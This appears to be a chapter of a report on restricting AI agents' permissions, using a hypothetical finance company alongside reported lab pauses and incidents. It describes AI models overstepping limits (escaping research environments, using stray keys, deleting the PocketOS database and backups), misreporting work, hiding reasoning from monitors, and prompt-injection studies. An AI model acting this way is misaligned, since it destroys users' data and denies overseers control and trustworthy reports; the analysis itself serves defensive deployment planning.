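OpenAI has also stopped models from advancing or stopped work on them. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

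OpenAI stopped a wider range of work in September. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. It then kept on hold the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

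The number of calls an agent can make before someone stops it is its call rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. If the company's payment tool allowed ten payments an hour, 25 could go out in two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction. That would remove most of the delay, but three payments would still go out in the 18 minutes before a person started looking. A rate limit therefore helps even a company that can stop a model within seconds of deciding to.

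During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In a separate review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found others, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A gap in monitoring could make the evidence for every later step unreliable by keeping errors out of the record.

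In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its reason was that the model did not do well enough at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Exame, 2026).

The published results make it hard to tell how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed these problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last one released. Most alignment results were similar, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. A new model can improve on a withheld version and still be worse than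 the released one on the problem that caused that version to be withheld. A customer who already uses GPT-6 Astra should therefore start GPT-6.2 Astra at the first stage of permissions and check its reports against the log of tool calls.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable, making the argument harder to complete than for an aircraft. It also accepts that the process slows releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on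 the November scheme.

An assessment by Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, shows what such an argument might contain. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not reward the model for undermining its safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke it to do so.
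- It has not tried to do so during internal use.
- If it planned to, monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the model could hide an attempt, so the third claim depends on the fourth. It is also easier for a reader to see what would refute each claim than it would be with a long table of scores.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The blog's author welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

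The company can write a one-page version for each step. For the fourth step, it would claim that no unattended payment can exceed $2,000, that unmatched payments cannot exceed $20,000, and that 500 payments in a row were correct. Only the third claim depends on the model. The first two are about the payment tool, and someone can verify them in an afternoon by trying to get past the limits.

### Misuse and conduct at other laboratories

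Developers may restrict a model because they fear what users would do with it, or because they do not yet trust the model's own conduct. News reports often call both reasons "safety".

| Model or activity | Limit | What the developer guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Selected organisations only | Misuse by attackers |
| Daybreak and Rosalind programmes (OpenAI) | Strongest capabilities only for vetted specialists | Misuse in cyberattacks and biology |
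| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No release | The model's conduct |
| Cybersecurity evaluations and some training (Anthropic, August) | Halted for several weeks | The models' conduct and weak containment |
| Next frontier model (Anthropic, November) | First stage of training delayed to January | Theft of the model, and its conduct |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Restricted start | "Safety concerns" |

Vetting customers can reduce misuse by keeping attackers away from the model, but it doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions when it works for an honest finance office. Early access to a restricted model therefore shows that the developer trusts the company, but it doesn't justify skipping a stage in widening the model's permissions.

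Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly to prevent misuse, because the model was very good at finding flaws in software. In August, after incidents in which its models themselves entered real systems, the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, paused riskier training environments, and improved its containment and monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the incidents showed poor operational security, as well as motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

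Similar conduct appeared outside those evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October or earlier in which Claude got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but submitting a form cannot be undone unless the recipient agrees to discard it.

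Exame reports that in November Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next model, the first stage of building it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore makes pre-training conditional on that progress, well before the model can take any action.

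Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group at first, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Those concerns may or may not have included the model's own conduct. A customer offered the model should ask Google whether they did, because only concerns about conduct would call for a longer shadow run.

### The dispute over learning from deployment

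OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from gradual deployment as one of the company's principles. No fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will encounter in real work. The model for long tasks is a good argument for gradual deployment, because OpenAI discovered how the model behaved while the company could still withdraw access.

Real use can also reveal unexpected errors in test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reasoned a lot about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaves well only when watched would presumably respect them less often in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

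The objection is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it, notice it and can still intervene. OpenAI's first lesson from the long-running model came from a failure that included a publication nobody could take back. The failure did OpenAI little harm, but OpenAI had not chosen in advance how much harm the first failure would do.

OpenAI accepts part of this objection. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use, or too serious to risk there, so OpenAI uses other AI agents to search for them by varying tasks and test environments. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The document also notes that safeguards that block actions make it harder to learn how the model would act without them. The company with the $2,000 payment limit likewise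 learns less about how its model would handle larger payments.

Some failures might never show up as incidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, considers a developer that automates its AI research with a model, unaware that the model has hidden aims. The model could then influence its successors while the developer saw only ordinary work, so more use would not reveal the failure.

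Which side is right depends on what limits the loss. At the company's fourth step, the payment tool caps the loss at $20,000 whatever the model does, so learning from use is reasonable. A model that can break into the systems that enforce its limits removes that protection, as happened at OpenAI in July and, on a smaller scale, in September. For such models, the developer first needs evidence that the containment would hold against a model trying to escape, and ordinary use is a dangerous way to get it. The earlier argument about the value of waiting also supports testing first, because containment tests can supply information before anyone takes the irreversible step.

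Some people inside the laboratories now doubt that the most capable models can pass such a gate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some wanted future models kept for internal use, and others wanted training to stop. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check these accounts or tell how many staff agree.

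OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and mentioned the delay to its next model. Neither company announced a general halt. Exame notes that OpenAI had begun offering a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the article appeared, though this was not one of the unreleased models in question.

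On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI wants shared standards because it lost ground to competitors when it paused in September. Amodei's proposal of the same day goes further in that, according to Mathur, it would require a risk assessment before training or internal deployment begins and let regulators block either.

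The difference matters for the employees' suggestion to keep the strongest models inside the laboratories. That would stop most misuse by outsiders, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Most of the models that got out of OpenAI's research environments in July and September were unavailable to the public.

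## When a well-proven model should still be restricted

Some permissions are unsafe to give any model, however long and good its record, so the stages in the previous section should not end with a model receiving every permission. A well-documented example is the April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, the supplier to car-rental firms mentioned earlier.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where the company tries out changes. The model had been on general release for about eleven weeks. When the agent ran into login details that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

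Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the founder, Crane, wrote more than 30 hours later. Crane reports that the agent looked for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key for adding and removing web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation on the account. A single nine-second call deleted the live database. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the call deleted them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

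The next day was a Saturday, and customers were arriving at rental firms that couldn't find their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's statement matches the founder's account of how the deletion happened but differs on two points. The founder wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower keys for a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. The founder also believed that three months of data might be gone. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and it recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the founder confirmed the recovery on 27 April, although Techzine describes the data from recent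 months as only partly recovered.

PocketOS therefore got its data back only because another company had a copy, which makes the deletion R3 in the classes described earlier. The danger was already known eleven days earlier, when a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume and an employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (sic) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface and to the backups.

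### A similar loss with a week-old model

Within a week of Claude Opus 5's release, a developer connected it to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands without asking for approval. About ten minutes later the database was empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July.

| | PocketOS, April | Personal website, July |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, out for about eleven weeks | Claude Opus 5, out for less than a week |
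| Task | Routine work in staging | Repairs to the database's structure |
| Access | A key found on disk, valid for the whole account | The live database, with the developer's permission |
| Mistake | Assumed the deletion would affect only staging | Used the live database as a disposable one |
| Loss | The database and the backups on its volume | All 22 tables |
| Recovery | All data, according to Railway | Most of the content |

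The agent in July was using Prisma, a program for managing databases. To plan a change, Prisma rebuilds the database's structure in a scratch copy called a shadow database, which it wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (in Russian) that user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools were deleted, and that the agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done.

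The developer complained that older models had never wiped the database. This is weak evidence that the model's newness was to blame, because nobody knows how many sessions the older models had run or what access they had. Many people tried Opus 5 that week, and those whose databases were unharmed had no reason to post about it. A new model may well behave in unfamiliar ways, but two incidents can't show how much that matters without a count of sessions.

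The permissions explain more, because if neither agent had been able to delete live data, each mistake would have produced an error message. The same would be true for any model, and for the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume, a case in which no AI model was mentioned. A user of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported in *Critical Bug Report* that an agent emptied a database while trying to reset a password.

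A user's good experience doesn't remove the danger either. *«Это же безумие»*, an article on the Russian news site Life.ru, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 erased the contents of a developer's system drive in October. He had often let agents work for hours without trouble, and he had switched off the permission checks. He restored about 98 per cent of the data from daily backups.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools for such losses. He works for Prisma, which was promoting a new version, so he had a reason to present the problem as one his product solves. Still, the new version removes the shadow database and the reset command, which protects the user no matter which model makes the mistake. He also says that warnings failed in older tools because the warning itself named the option for overriding it, and an agent trying to finish its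 task would use that option.

Backups largely determine how much damage such a mistake does. In November, an agent correcting page numbers deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but Dropbox still had copies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A Swedish television production had no working backup when it lost a finished season in October. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites sources who blame an AI agent, while the broadcaster blames human error.

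### Many calls and identical copies

A model that is rarely wrong will still make many errors if it makes enough calls. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model exactly as the company in the example does, and it makes errors at the break-even rate of one in 12,500 irreversible calls. Together they make 8 million irreversible calls a month, of which 640 are wrong. After eight months, about 6,000 of the companies would still have a clean record, but none of them could use that record to predict which company would have the next error.

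Wider access also means more calls. If the company gave its agent ten times as much irreversible work, the average time between errors would fall from nearly 16 months to about seven weeks.

Many copies of a model can also fail at once, because they all have the same faults. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied one such fault by giving agents work that was already correct and then wrongly blaming that work for a later problem. The agents had no access to the facts that would have shown whether the work was at fault, so they should have left it alone and asked for evidence. Across 365 such tasks, models damaged the correct work in anywhere from 12.5 per cent of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7).

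GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 to 50 per cent of runs under each of four agent programs. In one task, it removed the certificate a website needed for secure connections, even though it had recognised that there was no replacement. Moving the model to another of the four programs would not have fixed the fault.

If a popular accounting program changed its invoice layout, the company's model might start reading the wrong line as the account number. Every copy could then make the same mistake on the same morning. If the company ran 20 copies, each with its own limit of $20,000 in unmatched payments, it could lose $400,000, so the copies should share one limit.

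### Hostile text

An agent processes its user's request and everyone else's text in the same way, so it may follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, an invoice or an email. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), one model never approved access its user hadn't requested when web pages were harmless, but it did so in all ten runs when a page contained hostile text. Another model did so in four of ten runs with hostile text.

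Ordinary use is a poor guide to this danger. If none of the company's 6,400 calls involved an attack, the record contains no evidence about how the model responds to one. Attackers also search for wordings that work. Once they find one, they can send it to every company that uses the model, and an error rate that had been steady for months may rise within a day.

Text that does not look like an instruction can still lead an agent to make a destructive change. When Mao and colleagues put their false accusation in the project's own files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in about 40 per cent of runs. A colleague who was honestly mistaken could write the same note.

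If the company's agent could change the bank details on a supplier's record, one convincing fraudulent email might redirect every later payment. It's safer to leave that change to a person who calls the supplier to confirm it, even if the agent has run for years without an incident.

### New tools and stray keys

Giving a model a new tool can change how it uses the tools it already had. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27 per cent of runs under Claude Code and 43 per cent under OpenCode, a different agent program. MiniMax-M3's rate fell from 42 per cent under Claude Code to 33 per cent under OpenCode. The company can't predict from its model's record under the old program whether the model would do more or less damage under a new one.

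An agent can also acquire a tool that nobody meant to give it. PocketOS had not decided to let the agent delete volumes, but it had left a key that allowed the agent to do so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a request.

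Blocking a tool does little if a key for the same operation is on the machine. When the company lists what its agent may do, it has to include everything the agent could do with the keys it can reach.

### Losses that no saving can repay

Suppose the company's agent could delete outdated backups once a month. Having a person do this instead costs $4 each time, or $48 a year. If a wrong deletion would close a company worth $3 million, the break-even error rate is 1 in 750,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate is below this would take about 2.25 million deletions without an error, or 187,500 years at twelve deletions a year.

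The severity ceiling described earlier should therefore apply even to a proven model, partly to protect outsiders such as PocketOS's customers, who never agreed to depend on one access key. Forty-seven months without an incident would be evidence of a low error rate on routine calls, but this deletion would be just as damaging.

### How people supervise a familiar agent

People tend to give an agent more access as they get used to it. Anthropic's study of its customers, published in February 2026, looked at this tendency in Claude Code. It also looked at a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 0.8 per cent of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way.

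| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

For automatic approval, "new" means users with fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" means those with about 750. Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users have come to trust the agent, so they let it work but still watch and step in when it goes wrong.

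The figures are also compatible with fading attention. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Many of these interruptions steer the work rather than catch a dangerous call. The people who interrupt may also not be the ones who switched on automatic approval, and those who had a bad experience may have left before their 750th session. The rise in interruptions is evidence against users simply ceasing to pay attention, but we can learn little from it about irreversible calls such as the one at PocketOS, which left nine seconds to interrupt.

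The percentages are limited because Claude itself rated the sampled calls, and Anthropic could not read most of the underlying data for privacy reasons. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is an upper bound. The share of irreversible calls is so low that small errors could distort it. If Claude wrongly marked 4 in every 1,000 reversible calls as irreversible, half of the 0.8 per cent would be mistakes. Claude also couldn't determine whether a customer had a backup, or whether a trade was real or part of a test. The company should therefore count its own irreversible calls, as it did when it sorted them.

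### Approving without reading

Approval prompts offer little protection if people don't read them carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of theirs. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reader would also accept most requests if most were harmless.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so hearing about a case like PocketOS may not make developers more careful. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully,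 and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them.

Poor approvals also appear in reports of actual damage. In the 290 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. A prompt to run an installation script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

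*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI agent better when they set rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another had an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

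The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they had approved 133 themselves. By these figures, the group that reviewed every action still let through about 40 per cent of the overreach.

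The three systems differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. But it does show a weakness of "ask" as a safe default. If the agent doesn't need a permission, setting it to "never" protects the company without relying on anyone's attention.

### What gates and automatic reviewers achieve

Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards against the false accusations, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs. Under an evidence rule, the agent was instructed to present new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work. A gate in the surrounding program blocked these actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again. Another version of the gate turned on only when the recent conversation showed warning signs, such as the agent accepting blame without evidence.

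| Safeguard | Runs with a false admission | Runs with damage to correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 42% |
| Evidence rule | 17% | 13% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23% | 12% |
| Gate active only after warning signs | 19% | 11% |

The gate on irreversible actions reduced damaging runs by about 72 per cent, though it left more false admissions than the evidence rule. A gate is useful because it can stop a call even after the agent has accepted a wrong idea.

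The written rule reduced damage almost as much, by 69 per cent, so a good instruction is worth having. But an instruction leaves every tool available, and the PocketOS agent had instructions against destructive commands when it deleted the database. The gate in the experiment was also fairly lenient, because the agent could open it by citing evidence. A gate that only a person can open might stop more damage if that person reads the request.

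Every accusation in the experiment was false, so the results don't show how often a gate would delay a repair that was needed. The false admissions matter too, because staff who believe one may look for a fault in the wrong place. These admissions are also a reason not to rely on the PocketOS agent's written confession, which news reports quoted widely. The logs show that the agent deleted the volume, but its explanation of why may be only a plausible story.

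An automatic reviewer can check far more calls than a person can. In the system that Anthropic describes, a second model examines calls that could do harm and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. It blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says the reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

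In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The agent misread the limits of its instructions in much the same way, so its errors and the reviewer's are probably not independent.

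If a reviewer missed 17 per cent of the company's wrong calls, the upper bound of 1 in 2,100 from eight clean months would become about 1 in 12,500 for errors that got through, almost exactly the rate the company needs. If it missed 30 per cent, the bound would be about 1 in 7,000, which is too high. This reviewer would probably do worse on payments, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the documents the agent has read, so it couldn't detect that an account number differs from the one on the invoice. A payment tool that compares the account numbers would help the company more than a general reviewer.

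### The case against restricting a proven model

Every restriction has drawbacks, starting with the delays described earlier. An isolated environment needs new settings for each new task, and some work is impossible without network access. Supervision is tiring even when it succeeds. Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

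Anthropic also argues that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet almost all Claude Code turns are far shorter. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

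Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument against requiring approval for every action, but the argument is sound, and the evidence on fatigue supports it. To avoid hundreds of prompts a session, some users turn approval off, leaving themselves with no protection. In some cases, software can safely reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report that isolating Claude Code's commands in a sandbox cut its prompts by 84 per cent.

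However, the evidence about unused capability doesn't justify letting a model take irreversible actions. A model that completes half of a set of long tasks fails the other half, and the METR estimate does not measure the damage those failures would do in real use. Anthropic says its session times and METR's task lengths are not directly comparable. A model that is ready to work unattended for hours may still not need a key that can delete backups.

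Restricting a few actions can make more autonomy acceptable elsewhere. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers asked for limits, a clear view of the agent's actions, or a way to reverse them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds that fewer approval prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. It also finds that checks on single payments need a limit on the total, since an attacker can split a large payment into small ones.

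### A test for each tool

The company can decide which tools to withhold by asking what the worst use of each would be if the model made a bad mistake or an attacker controlled it. It should withhold any tool whose misuse could destroy the means of recovery, remove the agent's own limits or cause a loss the company couldn't repair. It should also withhold anything the job doesn't need. The eight-month record helps here because it shows which permissions the agent has never used.

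A **gate** suits a tool that the job needs but whose effects staff can't undo, provided a limit or an approver can keep the loss bearable. The company can leave a tool **open** if staff have tested that they can undo its effects, or if the worst result is small and known. The daily limits described earlier still apply.

Applied to the company's present model, with the thirty-day store for deleted files in place, the test gives these results:

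| Tool or action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels and compare invoices | Open | Changes nothing |
| Correct stock, write drafts, place orders with a fixed cancellation fee | Open, with a daily limit | Staff can restore the record or pay a known fee |
| Move old files to the thirty-day store | Open, with a weekly review | Staff can restore them |
| Send a fixed form to a supplier's address on file | Open | At worst, the supplier gets a wrong date |
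| Pay bills under $2,000 | Gate: the tool checks the bank details and the total | 1,080 clean payments, and a loss of at most $20,000 |
| Pay larger bills | Gate: a person approves | Only 40 such payments in the record |
| Send other emails, change folder access, post public notices | Gate: a person approves | Nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Withhold | One hostile email could redirect later payments |
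| Delete backups, empty the store, create access keys, change its own permissions | Withhold | Removes the means of recovery or the limits |

The clean record matters for small payments because the company needed about 500 clean payments before letting the tool's limits replace a person, and the present model has more than twice that many. The last two rows stay the same, because the reason for withholding those powers doesn't depend on how often the model errs.

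If 240 of the 340 monthly emails fit the fixed form, a person has to approve the other 100, along with five larger payments, ten access changes and ten notices. Those 125 checks cost $500 a month, while checking all 500 irreversible calls would cost $2,000. A person would have about six checks each working day, which is few enough to read every one.

The company could reconsider the ban on deleting backups if it kept a second set with another provider, under a key the agent could not access. It could then recover from a wrong deletion, and a person could approve each deletion request. The company would first have to test the second set by restoring its records from it.
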